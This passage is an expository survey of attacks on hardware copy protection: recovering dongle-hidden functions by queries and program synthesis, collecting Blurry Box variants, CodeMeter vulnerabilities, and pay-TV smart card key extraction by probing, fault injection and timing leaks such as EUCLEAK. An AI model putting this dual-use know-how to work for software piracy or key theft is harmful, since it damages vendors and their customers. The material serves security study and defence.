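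AES differs from the rest in that the copier can have enough information to identify the key but no practical way to work it out. Two recorded input blocks and their outputs almost certainly fit only one key.

A vendor could limit the dongle to 1,000 queries an hour. Filling the two-byte table would then take nearly three days and the three-byte table almost two years, but the copier could still immediately collect the answers needed to recover the cubic polynomial.

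### Branches and hidden state

Real functions contain branches. Roofcalc, for example, might use one snow-load formula below 1,500 metres and another above. A copier who tests only low altitudes will recover the first formula and may not suspect that the second exists. Once he has seen both formulas, he can find the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. If altitudes run from 0 to 4,095 metres, 12 queries are enough to locate it to the metre.

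Rare branches are harder to notice. If a branch applies to a share p of all inputs, the chance that N random queries all miss it is

(1 − p)ᴺ

The chance that random queries all miss a branch that applies to one input in a thousand is 37% after 1,000 queries and 0.7% after 5,000. The copier will almost certainly miss a branch that only one 32-bit value triggers, but hardly any customer will reach it either. The vendor does better with a case that is rare among random numbers but common in carpentry, such as one standard beam size. The copier can respond by testing inputs that describe realistic roofs.

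Code is harder to recover when the dongle has hidden state. If it keeps a value from one call and uses it in the next, as SmartProt can, the same query may give different answers, so the copier has to study sequences of queries. Two successive two-byte queries have 2³² combinations, and trying each pair from a fresh start would take about 2.7 years, not counting the time to reset the dongle. The copier can avoid most of this work if he discovers that the state is something simple, such as a running total.

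### How far a plain recording goes

The copier may not need the whole function if the program uses only a small part of it. O'Donnell, Suh and colleagues measured this in *Memoization Attacks and Copy Protection in Partitioned Applications* (2006), for programs with some procedures hidden in protected hardware. They mention dongles as one kind of suitable hardware, but ran their experiments on a simulator of the AEGIS secure processor.

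O'Donnell and colleagues consider a weaker attacker than the copier described so far. He only replays what he recorded while the program ran normally, without choosing queries or studying the visible code. The AEGIS processor complicates the replay table, because a hidden procedure can read the computer's ordinary memory as it runs, and the value at one address may determine which address it reads next. They therefore arranged the records as a branching structure, in which each value read selects the next step.

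One test of the attack used gzip, a file compression program. After one file was recorded, the table contained the outputs for 38% of the calls to a procedure named bi_reverse when gzip processed a different file. After four files, it contained the outputs for 97% of the calls, or 1,741 of 1,797. For another procedure, huft_build, it contained the outputs for none of the 27 calls. This is partly because bi_reverse has 11 lines of assembly code and huft_build has 438. The rest of gzip also passes bi_reverse only a small set of values, whatever file the user chooses.

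The table answered 97% of the calls, but it is still not a working copy because it had no answer for the other 56. The procedure reverses the order of the bits in a number, and a person who noticed that from a few examples could write a working replacement in minutes.

O'Donnell and colleagues argue that an attacker with no idea what the procedure does can't improve on the table, however much computing power he has. If he has recorded L of G equally likely inputs, and the procedure returns s outputs with k possible values each, his chance of answering the next call correctly is

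L/G + (1 − L/G) × (1/k)ˢ

With 1,000 of 65,536 inputs recorded and a single two-byte output, the attacker's chance of answering correctly is about 1.5%, nearly all of it from inputs already in the table. This figure assumes that he has no idea what form the function takes. If he guesses that the function above is linear, he can predict every answer after four queries. O'Donnell and colleagues concede that human intuition is often the most important factor in such attacks and that they leave it out of their model.

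O'Donnell and colleagues propose two tests that vendors can run before choosing what to hide. One counts how many new inputs a procedure receives as the program processes more data. For gzip's ct_tally, the count reached 83,226 after four files and did not rise with a fifth, which suggests that ct_tally is a poor choice to hide. The other test estimates how much the rest of the program uses the procedure's outputs. By this measure huft_build scored only 96, against 390,657 for inflate_codes, although huft_build had resisted the recording completely. The tests can disagree, and the researchers advise vendors to use several and interpret them cautiously.

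### Hiding slices instead of whole functions

Zhang and Gupta (2003) had already proposed a systematic way to choose the hidden code in *Hiding program slices for software security*. They split a program into open components, which run on the customer's insecure machine, and hidden components, which run on a secure one. An algorithm builds the hidden components by slicing. A slice is the set of statements that directly or indirectly affect a chosen variable at a chosen point in the program.

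In Roofcalc, a slice for the beam's thickness might include two lines of the snow-load function, a condition from the timber lookup and a loop that adds up the weight of the tiles. The copier would then find gaps in several functions instead of one missing function with a clear purpose.

Zhang and Gupta argue that filling such gaps is complex, and they developed an analysis to measure how complex. They applied it to several large Java programs and also measured the slowdown from splitting. Such an analysis is needed because slicing doesn't make the hidden arithmetic any harder. If the two missing lines calculate a linear function, a copier who can control their inputs needs only a few queries to recover it. O'Donnell and colleagues complained that the slicing proposal did not address whether the hidden code would stay secret. That seems too harsh given Zhang and Gupta's analysis, although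 analyzing code can't show what a determined person will guess.

In *Empirical Assessment of the Effort Needed to Attack Programs* (2019), Viticchié, Regano and colleagues gave 87 master's students in Turin two hours to make a spaceship in a small game move twice as fast. Some students had the complete source code. For the others, a slicing tool had moved either one larger piece or several small pieces of the movement code to a server.

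Of the 28 students given the complete code, 25 (89%) succeeded. The success rate fell to 67% when one larger piece of the code was on the server, and to 52% when several small pieces were. The average time hardly changed, ranging from 93 to 99 minutes.

The advantage of small pieces appears to contradict Thales's claim that larger blocks are harder to guess, but each group had only about 30 students, so a difference of 15 percentage points could easily be chance. The students' task also differed from a copier's. They had to change what the game did while the server was still available, and in the unprotected game they could do that just by calling a movement function twice. Someone copying Roofcalc has to replace the missing code, because his customers won't have the dongle.

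### Program synthesis

Program synthesis automates the search for a replacement by generating candidate programs and keeping those whose outputs match the recorded ones. *Sciduction* (2012) describes an early use of this against malicious software, whose authors often obfuscate it to hinder analysis. The method treats the obfuscated program as an oracle, meaning the analyst can run it on any input and see the output, and tries to rebuild fragments of the program from a small number of queries.

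The best-known later tool is Syntia, which Blazytko, Contag and colleagues (2017), in *Syntia*, tested on mixed Boolean-arithmetic. This kind of obfuscation combines ordinary arithmetic with operations on bits. For example, a program can replace x + y with

(x ⊕ y) + 2 × (x ∧ y)

where ∧ keeps only the bits that are 1 in both numbers. For x = 5 and y = 3, this gives 6 + 2 × 1 = 8. An obfuscator can repeat such replacements until a simple addition fills a page. Someone who looks only at inputs and outputs still sees 5 and 3 go in and 8 come out, so the extra length makes no difference.

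Syntia records the instructions that a program executes and divides the recording into short windows. It feeds random values into each window to get pairs of inputs and outputs, according to the software's page, RUB-SysSec's *Syntia*. Then it searches for a short expression that produces the same outputs. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which completes partial expressions at random, scores the results, and spends more time on those whose completions scored well.

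Syntia recovered 489 of 500 randomly generated expressions. It also recovered more than 94% of the arithmetic handlers in VMProtect and Themida, two commercial products that translate a program into instructions for an artificial processor. A handler is the code that carries out one of those instructions, such as an addition.

These are attacks on obfuscated code that the attacker has on his own computer, and the success rates don't apply to dongles. Syntia can cut a long calculation into windows and solve each separately, whereas a dongle shows only what enters and leaves the entire hidden function. The number of candidates grows very quickly with the length of the calculation. With three variables and six operations to choose from, the number of ways to write an expression with n operations is

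Cₙ × 6ⁿ × 3ⁿ⁺¹

where Cₙ is the number of ways to place the brackets. This gives 54 expressions with one operation, about 238 million with five, and about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ with ten. Many of them are equivalent, and a good search skips most of the rest, but a ten-step function is still a far larger problem than ten one-step functions.

Blazytko and colleagues say that synthesis is limited only by the complexity of what the code computes, so writing a simple function in a complicated way before moving it into the dongle doesn't protect it from synthesis. The attacker also may not need a perfect result. *AI-based Blackbox Code Deobfuscation* (2021) describes such methods as rarely sound or complete, but often good enough. A replacement that is wrong for one input in a million would probably be good enough for a pirate.

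### Solvers and language models

Some later methods work better because they use more than inputs and outputs. Coniglio's method in *Combining program synthesis and symbolic execution to deobfuscate binary code* first analyses the code to divide it into independent parts, then looks up replacements in a precomputed table. He reports better results than earlier synthesis tools on three sets of 500 obfuscated expressions. A dongle prevents the first step because the copier has no code to analyse.

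*Function Recovery Attacks in Gate-Hiding Garbled Circuits using SAT Solving* (2026) studies a problem closer to the copier's. A garbled circuit is a cryptographic method of computing a function without revealing the values inside it. The gate-hiding kind also conceals what each logic gate does. The attacker knows how the gates connect but not their types. He sends inputs, collects outputs and turns each pair into a condition that the unknown gates must satisfy. A SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy many conditions at once, then searches for gate types that meet these conditions.

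In one version of the attack, the circuit also has secret inputs that never change, and the solver looks for these and the gate types together. With 16 possible types, 50 hidden gates and 32 secret bits, there would be

16⁵⁰ × 2³² = 2²³²

combinations. Nobody could try them one by one, but a solver can sometimes rule out enormous groups of them at a time. It also doesn't have to find the original circuit. Any combination that behaves the same for the inputs the attacker controls will do, which is all the copier wants from a dongle with a secret constant.

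The copier doesn't normally have the wiring diagram that this attack requires. But he may have an equivalent if a building standard or an older release gives him the form of a function and the vendor has changed only the constants.

The recent studies of language models also assume access to code. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) is about pseudocode, the readable approximation of a program that a decompiler produces. *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (2025) notes that language models can partly restore obfuscated code, but tend to write code that doesn't compile or behaves differently from the original. It combines the models with KLEE, a tool that works out which inputs send a program down each path, and training on KLEE's results improved the models' output.

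None of this transfers directly to code inside a chip. But a language model could read the visible part of Roofcalc, identify it as a program for roof beams, and suggest several snow-load formulas for the copier to test with a few queries. These suggestions would supply some of the background knowledge that O'Donnell and colleagues left out of their model. Nobody seems to have published a test of this against a dongle, so we don't know how often it would work.

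### What is worth hiding

The vendor has trouble finding a function that fits in the dongle, is useful to Roofcalc and is hard for a copier to replace. A snow-load formula fits easily, but a copier can learn it from a few dozen queries. AES also fits and withstands as many queries as a copier could make, but if the dongle encrypted the snow load, the host would have to decrypt it before Roofcalc could use it. The key would then be on the host, where the copier could look for it. The dongle could instead decrypt the timber table, which Roofcalc does need, but the copier can record the decrypted table.

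Encryption helps more when a result goes back into the dongle. One hidden function could calculate the snow load and return it encrypted. Roofcalc would store it and later pass it to a second hidden function, which would decrypt it and calculate the thickness. The copier could no longer study the two functions separately, but he could still study them as one because the final thickness has to be readable. If the combined formula is simple, the encryption hinders him little.

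Between simple formulas and ciphers are functions with many inputs, branches and some hidden state, such as the one that plans the carpenter's cuts. A table is out of the question. For 12 rafters, each with 4,000 possible lengths, it would need

4,000¹² ≈ 1.7 × 10⁴³

entries. But that only rules out a table. Cryptographers have spent decades trying to recover AES keys from chosen inputs and outputs, whereas nobody has tested a carpentry function in this way, and it may have patterns that its programmer never noticed.

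The copier also doesn't have to reproduce the vendor's cutting plan exactly. He could use one of the published methods for cutting material with little waste, which have existed for decades. The carpenter might lose slightly more wood than with the original, but probably wouldn't notice.

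## CodeMeter and Blurry Box: keys in the dongle, code on the host

A function small enough to run in a dongle is often simple enough for an attacker to reproduce. Blurry Box avoids the dongle's size limit by running the protected code on the host, where the attacker can read and save it. Each run exposes only some of the code, so the attacker has to keep running the program to collect the rest.

The dongle maker Wibu-Systems developed Blurry Box with the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) and the FZI Research Center for Information Technology. The three partners won the German IT Security Prize, worth 100,000 euros, as KIT's *German IT Security Prize Goes to Karlsruhe* (2014) reports. Wibu-Systems later built the method into CodeMeter, its main product for protecting and licensing software. CodeMeter's dongle, the CmStick, keeps its keys in a smart card chip. CodeMeter also includes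 an envelope, AxProtector, and a tool that encrypts individual functions.

Blurry Box follows a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed for military ciphers in 1883, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *Blurry Box Encryption Scheme and Why It Matters to Industrial IoT* (Winzenried, Müller-Quade and colleagues, 2017) argues that most copy protection breaks this rule and so lasts only until an attacker works out the method. Oliver Winzenried is the chief executive of Wibu-Systems, and his co-authors come from KIT and FZI.

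### How a protected function runs

Broadnax, Huber and colleagues build the scheme up one measure at a time in *Towards Efficient Software Protection Obeying Kerckhoffs’s Principle using Tamper-proof Hardware*. The vendor first cuts the program into blocks and encrypts each block under its own key, then encrypts those keys under a secret key that stays in the dongle. When Roofcalc needs a block, it sends the encrypted key to the dongle. The dongle returns the decrypted key, and the host uses it to decrypt the block.

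As described so far, Blurry Box is a key-holding dongle with many content keys instead of one. Someone could copy the whole program by using Roofcalc for a few days and saving each block as it appeared in memory.

The second measure makes that collection much larger. The vendor divides a block's possible inputs into segments and copies the block once for each segment. He then alters each copy, called a variant, so that it gives correct results within its segment and wrong ones outside it. Roofcalc's snow-load function might have 15 variants, each covering 200 metres of altitude between sea level and 3,000 metres. A carpenter who builds in only one valley might never need more than two.

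A small function called a wrapper chooses the variant. It runs inside the dongle because, if it ran on the host, the copier could read from it which segments exist and which variants he still lacks. When the carpenter enters an altitude of 640 metres, Roofcalc passes the number to the dongle, where the wrapper selects variant 4 and returns its number. Roofcalc then sends the dongle the encrypted key of variant 4, receives the decrypted key, decrypts the variant and runs it.

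AppOnChip would have returned only the snow load. With Blurry Box, the host calculates the snow load itself, using code that anyone with a debugger can save. In exchange, the vendor can protect functions that would never fit into a dongle. The function that plans the carpenter's cuts, for example, could use the host's full memory and speed.

Functions that run thousands of times a second are still unsuitable, because each new input needs a call to the dongle. Broadnax and colleagues found that most of the slowdown came from communicating with the dongle and little from decrypting variants. Their scheme did not need significantly more dongle calls than their industrial partner's existing products, but they had not yet benchmarked it thoroughly.

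### Keeping the copier from asking for every key

The person copying Roofcalc has a dongle with a valid licence, and the program's files contain all the encrypted keys. Without further protection, he could send the keys to the dongle one by one and decrypt every variant in an afternoon.

The vendor therefore adds traps, which are false variants that Roofcalc never uses. If anyone asks the dongle to decrypt the key to a trap, the dongle locks itself and the licence becomes invalid. With 1,000 real variants and 100 traps, a copier who chose at random would decrypt about ten real variants on average before hitting a trap.

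The dongle also stores which variant its wrapper has just chosen and accepts only a request for that one next. Any other request locks the dongle, even one for a genuine variant. This check would catch most of the attempts the traps are meant to catch. It also stops two copies of Roofcalc from sharing one dongle at the same time, because their requests would get mixed up. According to Winzenried and colleagues, an attacker can't return to an earlier point in the program without running it again from the start.

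Finally, the vendor attaches a message authentication code to each encrypted key and wrapper. This is a short check value that nobody can produce without a key stored in the dongle. It prevents a copier from altering a wrapper or sending his own code to the dongle, the weakness Maña and colleagues criticised in ABYSS.

Wibu-Systems' commercial version also uses delays. In its account of the contest described below, the company credits traps and "decryption delays" with stopping attackers who try every possibility, but does not say how long the delays are. If each delay lasted one second, 100,000 decryptions would take about 28 hours. But a carpenter whose session needed 50 variants would wait 50 seconds, unless the dongle could distinguish the carpenter from an attacker.

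A copier whose dongle is locked loses one licence, and may be willing to buy several. A wrongly locked dongle could stop an honest customer's work. Winzenried and colleagues acknowledge that vendors need experience with the tools to avoid false alarms.

### Collecting variants by using the program

None of these measures stops a copier from running Roofcalc and saving the variants it decrypts. Broadnax and colleagues call this a Copy-and-Paste attack and accept that they can't prevent it. They argue that copying all of a large program this way would take an impractical number of runs.

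An incomplete collection is less useful than it sounds. Suppose that a copier's variants cover 98% of the choices that users' inputs lead to, and that a session with Roofcalc makes 50 independent choices. The chance that the session finishes without reaching a gap is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

so nearly two sessions in three would fail. For 95% of sessions to finish, the collection would have to cover about 99.9% of choices.

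How long this takes depends on the number of variants. If Roofcalc had 1,000 variants and used them all equally often, the copier would reach 98% after about 3,900 choices, or 78 sessions, and 99.9% after about 138 sessions. He could write a script to run those in a day or two. With a million variants, he would need about 78,000 sessions to reach 98%, which would take a year and a half of continuous running at ten minutes a session. He could shorten this by sharing the work with other owners of the program, because a decrypted variant is ordinary code that works on any computer.

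Real users don't choose evenly or independently. Most houses stand at moderate altitudes and have ordinary roofs, so the copier would soon have the variants most carpenters need. His copy might then work every day for one carpenter but always fail for another who builds ski lodges. The gzip experiment showed that a recording can cover some procedures far sooner than others, so a vendor can't assume a large program will be slow to collect.

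The copier also has to replace the wrapper, since his customers will have no dongle to select the variant. If the wrapper only compares an altitude with a list of limits, he can find those limits by binary search, as with any other branch, though he has to run the program again for each attempt.

### What the proof promises

Since nobody can rule out Copy-and-Paste attacks, Broadnax and colleagues try to show that no other attack works better. They compare two models. In the real model, the attacker has the encrypted program and a dongle and may do whatever he likes. In the ideal model, he can only run the program and save variants. They claim that for every attacker in the real model, there is one in the ideal model who gets the same number of variants with the same number of dongle calls.

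The claim rests on four assumptions:

- The encryption is secure, so that an encrypted variant reveals nothing about its contents.
- Nobody can forge the message authentication codes.
- Nobody can easily extract the key from the dongle.
- An attacker who has some of the variants can't easily work out any others.

The first two are standard assumptions about well-studied cryptography. Winzenried and colleagues replace them with a single, stronger assumption that the encryption stays secure even if the attacker can have other messages decrypted. This fits well because the attacker owns a dongle that decrypts messages for him. The third is the usual assumption about secure chips, and if it fails, the copier can decrypt every variant without worrying about traps.

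Unlike the others, the fourth assumption, which Broadnax and colleagues call the variant security assumption, concerns the vendor's program rather than the cryptography. It has to hold separately for each program, so a proof about Blurry Box can't establish it for Roofcalc. They sketch the security argument informally, and in 2018 they were still investigating which kinds of code satisfy this assumption and whether a tool could create suitable variants automatically.

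The theorem is stated in terms of variants and dongle calls, so it doesn't give the number of runs a copier needs to get a program he can sell. That number depends on how many variants there are and how people use the program.

### Guessing a missing variant

A simple example shows how the variant security assumption can fail. Suppose that Roofcalc calculates the snow load, in kilonewtons per square metre, as

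1 + (h/1000)²

where h is the altitude in metres. This formula is invented, but real ones also rise smoothly with altitude. The vendor replaces it with straight-line approximations, each accurate to within 0.01 in its own segment.

| Altitude | Variant |
|---|---|
| 0 to 200 m | 0.99 + 0.0002h |
| 200 to 400 m | 0.91 + 0.0006h |
| 400 to 600 m | 0.75 + 0.001h |

A copier has saved the first and third variants but not the second. The first gives 1.03 at 200 metres, and the third gives 1.15 at 400 metres. The straight line between these two points is 0.91 + 0.0006h, which is exactly the missing variant. He can work this out without knowing the original formula or anything about snow.

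This works because neighbouring variants of a smooth function have to give nearly the same result where they meet. The vendor can't avoid the problem by cutting the function into more pieces, because although the copier then has more variants to collect, each gap is narrower and easier to fill.

Broadnax and colleagues propose several ways to make variants differ more. The vendor can delete operations that hardly matter in a segment, or add redundant ones, such as multiplying by a function whose value there is close to one. This changes how the code looks but hardly affects its results, so it does little against a copier who fits a curve to the results. Approximations protect better when the original function behaves very differently from one segment to the next. Broadnax and colleagues add that it is enough if the function is complicated in one critical part of its range.

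Branches are probably the best source of variants. If one variant handles ordinary pitched roofs and another handles domes, a copier who has seen only the first can't derive the rules for the second without knowing how snow collects on a dome.

Broadnax and colleagues assume that the attacker lacks the specialist knowledge behind the program. They argue that a hacker may understand cryptography very well but not, for example, the mathematics behind a computer algebra system. They consider this assumption necessary for any software protection, because someone with that knowledge could write the program himself instead of attacking it.

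That is true of the whole program, but a copier with 98% of Roofcalc only has to fill the gaps, which might take an engineer with a building standard a few days. He may also accept a slightly wrong result, whereas the formal claim counts only variants he has actually obtained. The assumption is therefore much more plausible for an unusual program with unpublished methods than for one that implements published rules.

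Winzenried and colleagues list video games, image editors and feedback control systems as suitable programs. Games have many special cases, such as missions and hidden jokes, that appear only when a player does something particular. A copier can't work out the contents of a mission he hasn't seen from the ones he has. But players like to explore everything, and a group could collect the missions together.

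### The 2017 contest

Wibu-Systems tested Blurry Box in a public contest in 2017. Its *Hannover Messe* (2017) announced a prize of 50,000 euros for anyone who could make a protected computer game run without its dongle or an internet connection. The contest began on 15 May and lasted three weeks, according to *50.000 Euro for hacking the Blurry Box from WIBU-Systems*, published by the Horst Görtz Institute for IT security (HGI) at Ruhr University Bochum. Two of the three jurors were professors at that university, and the third directed another security institute.

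Each participant received the game and a dongle with a valid licence, so the contest tested the case that matters most, where the attacker is a paying customer. Wibu-Systems counted 315 participants, none of whom managed a full crack. Two people submitted entries, which the jury judged incorrect, but each received 1,000 euros for the attempt, according to Hannover Messe's *50,000-euro hack remains firmly uncracked*. Broadnax and colleagues add that no entry contained working program code.

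These accounts don't describe what the two entrants tried. They might have collected most of the variants and failed to join them, or they might never have got past the first layer of protection. The two possibilities would mean very different things for the security of the scheme.

Wibu-Systems announced the result under the title *Blurry Box, the Unbreakable Software Protection Technology* (2017), which goes much too far. The contest shows that the protection wasn't trivial to remove, and that at least a few hundred people with a genuine dongle did not remove it in three weeks. That is more evidence than most dongle makers have offered. But registering for a contest takes a minute, and nobody knows how many of the 315 worked on the game seriously. If 20 did, and each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that all of them would fail is

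0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

so even a protection with that weakness would survive one such contest in eight. A crack that needed two months of work would not have appeared at all. Someone who already knew how to break CodeMeter might also have preferred to keep the method to himself, since the winner had to explain it to the jury.

Wibu-Systems also chose the program to be tested, a game it wrote itself. Its partners consider games among the programs best suited to Blurry Box. CodeMeter's anti-debugging defences and obfuscation also protected the game, so the entrants may have failed because of this secret, conventional protection rather than the published scheme. A test of Kerckhoffs's principle would have removed those extra layers and given the entrants a full description of how the game was protected.

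Wibu-Systems claims that an attacker would find it easier to rewrite a protected program from scratch than to crack it. The contest can't support this claim, because nobody measured how long either task would take. Jörn Müller-Quade, a KIT cryptographer who helped develop Blurry Box, made a more modest claim: even theoretical work has to be tested in a hackers' contest, because only trials can show whether a model matches reality.

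### The earlier contests

The 2001 contest was for WibuKey, an older Wibu-Systems product. Participants had to find the results of a protected function that the company had put on its website. According to Wibu-Systems' *Copy Protection WIBU-KEY* (2002), the contest ran for 285 days and had over 300 registered participants, but nobody won the prize of 10,000 marks. The participants apparently had no matching dongle, in which case the contest mainly tested the encryption. A customer who wants to copy a program already has the dongle, so the result is weak evidence about whether he would succeed.

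The 2007 CodeMeter contest was more realistic. Wibu-Systems' *International proof of security* (2007) reports that 1,092 contestants from 27 countries received a CmStick and had six weeks. The stick contained a licence for one function of the test program but not for a second. To use the second function, contestants would have had to break the encryption or alter the licence, which is harder than copying something the dongle already decrypts.

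Nobody cracked the protection completely, but contestants from Germany, China and Poland sent partial solutions. Wibu-Systems paid 1,000 euros for each and said that they had suggested improvements. The partial solutions are in some ways more informative than the overall result, because they show that outsiders found something worth fixing within six weeks.

The 2007 dongles also locked themselves when they detected an attack. Many contestants worked on this problem, and some asked Wibu-Systems to reactivate their dongles. Locking evidently slowed the contestants down, though a commercial pirate could have bought another licence.

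Wibu-Systems held another contest in 2010, which it later described only as successful.

### Forged licences in CodeMeter's software

None of the contests covered the CodeMeter service that manages licences on the customer's computer. In 2020, the industrial security company Claroty disclosed six vulnerabilities in it, one of which let attackers forge licences.

The forgery exploited a mistake in how CodeMeter checked the digital signature on a licence file. An attacker could create a file that CodeMeter accepted as a genuine licence from an existing vendor. The flaw affected only CmActLicense files, which tie a licence to a computer instead of a dongle. It did not reveal the keys inside a CmStick, and Claroty did not report an attack on Blurry Box. But if a vendor sold Roofcalc with both kinds of licence, the dongle couldn't have stopped an attacker from forging the computer-based one.

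Claroty was more interested in attacks on customers than in piracy. Its researchers combined the forgery with a second flaw, which let a website install licences on a visitor's computer through an interface meant for CodeMeter's own use. An engineer who opened a malicious page could receive a forged licence that crashed his software.

Another flaw was in how CodeMeter generated the keys for its encrypted connection to other programs. Because of it, finding a key took a few seconds, when it might have taken days. The researchers could then read the company's proprietary protocol, write their own client and send commands to other computers running CodeMeter without logging in. According to the principle that Wibu-Systems was promoting for Blurry Box, knowing the protocol should not have been enough to do this.

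The most serious flaw was in the code that processed network messages, and it received the maximum severity score of 10. An attacker could use it to corrupt the service's memory over the network.

Claroty had reported its findings in February and April 2019, according to SecurityWeek. Wibu-Systems fixed some of the flaws that year and the rest in version 7.10a, released in August 2020. CISA's *Wibu-Systems CodeMeter (Update F)* lists the signature flaw as affecting versions before 6.90, so customers who kept their software current may have had that fix well before the public disclosure.

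Like Sentinel users, many CodeMeter customers depended on other companies for the update, because CodeMeter came bundled with products from Siemens, Rockwell Automation, ABB, Bosch and others. Claroty warned that users might not know it was on their machines. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, was still revising the advisory after February 2021 to add information from affected manufacturers. It knew of no public exploits aimed at these flaws. Besides recommending the update, CISA passed on Wibu-Systems' advice to run CodeMeter only as a client, so that it would not accept connections from other computers, and to disable the interface that websites could misuse.

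## Pay-television smart cards: extracted keys and shared keys

Wibu-Systems' contests lasted weeks and offered a fixed prize, whereas people have attacked the secure chips in pay-television cards for decades and could sell the result to thousands of viewers. The smart card in a satellite receiver is a dongle that holds a key, so its history shows what a vendor should expect if he sells Roofcalc with a dongle that unlocks the timber table.

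### How the card unlocks a broadcast

The broadcaster scrambles the picture with a content key that changes every few seconds, and sends short messages along with the picture. The receiver passes each message to the subscriber's card, which uses a permanent secret to work out the current content key from it. The card returns the key, and the receiver uses it to unscramble the picture.

The British satellite broadcaster BSkyB used the VideoCrypt system, which the computer scientist Markus Kuhn describes in *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems*. VideoCrypt cut each line of the analogue picture at a secret point and swapped the two pieces. Every 2.5 seconds, the smart card received a 32-byte message and calculated a 60-bit content key from it. The receiver combined this key with a frame counter to get new cutting points for every frame. The messages could also switch individual cards on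 or off.

All cards on a channel returned the same content key, because every household received the same encrypted signal. A satellite broadcaster can't send each subscriber a separately encrypted signal, the way a software vendor can encrypt each customer's copy of Roofcalc differently.

VideoCrypt's scrambling itself was also weak. Neighbouring lines of a picture look alike, so an attacker could find the cutting points by comparing lines. Kuhn shows a black-and-white picture recovered this way without any secret from the card. Digital television instead encrypts the compressed data, which removes the resemblance between lines.

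### Blocked, cloned and imitated cards

Some subscribers got free television without learning any secret. *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) reports that broadcasters enabled early cards for all channels, then sent signals to switch off the channels a subscriber had not paid for. To change its memory, the card needed a higher voltage, supplied through a separate contact. Subscribers covered this contact with tape and cancelled their subscriptions, and their cards kept working. Later cards generated the voltage internally.

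Cloning was a bigger problem because all VideoCrypt cards for a channel calculated the content key in the same way. A pirate who extracted the calculation from one card could sell any number of replacement cards. A computer connected to the receiver's card slot could also calculate the key, much as HASP4 emulators calculated the dongle's responses once crackers knew the secret function.

BSkyB responded with new cards. The generation Kuhn calls P09 used a completely different calculation from P07, and the broadcaster could include commands that made the card jump into deliberately obscure parts of its own code. Pirates had to reproduce the effects of that code on a different processor. Kuhn concludes that such tricks worked for only a few days. The P10 card had a custom chip beside its processor that would have been hard to copy, but Kuhn shows a pirate device that kept this chip from a genuine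 card and replaced only the processor.

The American satellite broadcaster DirecTV carried out the best-known countermeasure on 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl. According to press reports at the time, it had sent small pieces of code to its cards over the preceding months, and that evening it used them to disable altered cards by permanently changing part of their memory. Many viewers lost their free television at once. But pirates then sold adapters that got many of the disabled cards working again, and DirecTV eventually had to replace that generation of cards. The signal also did not affect a computer imitating a card, unless its software copied the card so faithfully that it executed the disabling command.

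### Getting secrets out of a chip

Attackers can open the chip, make it malfunction, or measure it while it works. Anderson and Kuhn describe the first two methods and report how much effort some of these attacks took.

In 1996, researchers reported exposing a working smart card processor with about $30 worth of tools from a pharmacy, and said this required no more than school chemistry. An attacker can then place fine needles on the internal wiring and read data as it moves between the processor and the memory. Laboratories could do much more. A group in Cambridge reverse engineered Intel's 80386, a far larger processor than a smart card's, in two weeks, and usually needed about six copies of a chip to get its layout right.

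Some pirates used a focused ion beam workstation, which can cut connections inside a chip and add new ones. With it, an attacker can disconnect most of the processor, leaving only the part that steps through the memory, and then read all the stored secrets with a single needle. The workstation cost several million dollars, but semiconductor companies rented out time on theirs.

An attacker can induce faults without opening the chip, because a very short disturbance in the supply voltage or clock signal can make the processor carry out a wrong instruction. Suppose a card counts down to zero as it sends an eight-byte answer. If a fault corrupts the test for zero, the card keeps sending whatever comes next in its memory, which may include its keys. The attacker doesn't know in advance which disturbance will do this, so he repeats the operation, varying the disturbance slightly, until extra bytes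 appear.

The voltage and clock sensors that chip makers add against such attacks also react to harmless fluctuations. Anderson and Kuhn describe a family of cards whose detector for low clock frequencies raised so many false alarms at startup that the cards' operating system stopped using it. Application programmers could still turn it on, but few did.

The least intrusive method is to measure a chip's power consumption, radiation and calculation time, which can all depend on the secret numbers it is processing. Rankl (2003), in *Overview about Attacks on Smart Cards*, dates timing attacks to 1995 and power analysis to 1998, and lists the first countermeasure to each known attack. Against power analysis, for example, chip makers added random delays and processors with steadier power consumption. He thought physical attacks were much less likely because few people had the equipment and knowledge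 for them. This is less reassuring for a broadcaster, because one successful specialist can supply all the pirates.

The attack on the Dallas DS5002FP, a security processor in some pay-TV systems, was cheaper than any of this laboratory work. The chip's maker claimed it had "the most sophisticated security features available in any microcontroller". It ran a program encrypted byte by byte in external memory, like the chip in Best's patents, which Anderson and Kuhn cite.

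Kuhn sent the processor guesses at encrypted instructions and watched its outputs for an effect he could recognise, without trying to break the cipher or open the chip. His equipment made more than 300 guesses a second, so it could try all 65,536 combinations of the first two bytes in less than four minutes. Later searches typically took fewer than 2,500 attempts, or about eight seconds, because he could reuse what he had learned from earlier ones. He could soon encrypt a short program of his own that made the processor output its entire memory.

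Kuhn's attack automated the work of the patient analyst Best had described. It took less than three months to develop in a student laboratory, with a personal computer and about $300 of other equipment. It revealed all the secrets of some of the pay-TV systems that used the chip.

Kuhn concludes that pirates will reverse engineer any security chip within weeks if they see a chance to make a million dollars from it. This is a judgement based on his experience with 1990s cards, and he doesn't say how many chips survived. Modern chips are much harder to probe, but a recent attack shows they can still leak their keys.

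### EUCLEAK and the dongles it affected

In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the security laboratory NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on a cryptographic library from the German chip maker Infineon. The attack recovers private keys for ECDSA, a widely used digital signature method based on elliptic curves.

For each signature, the chip chooses a new random number k and calculates

s = (h + r × d) / k mod n

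where h is a number derived from the message, r is a number derived from k, d is the permanent private key, and n is a fixed public number. Division here means division in arithmetic modulo n. The signature consists of r and s, so an attacker knows everything except k and d. If he learns k from a single signature, he can calculate the private key:

d = (s × k − h) / r mod n

With toy values of n = 23, s = 5, k = 5, h = 4 and r = 3, this gives d = (25 − 4) / 3 = 7.

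Infineon's library divided by k using a version of Euclid's algorithm whose running time depended on the numbers involved. Roche measured the chip's electromagnetic radiation and worked out k from how long the steps took. Rankl had listed making the calculation independent of the key as the remedy for timing leaks, an attack known since 1995. STMicroelectronics, a competitor, says that its certified chips do this division in constant time.

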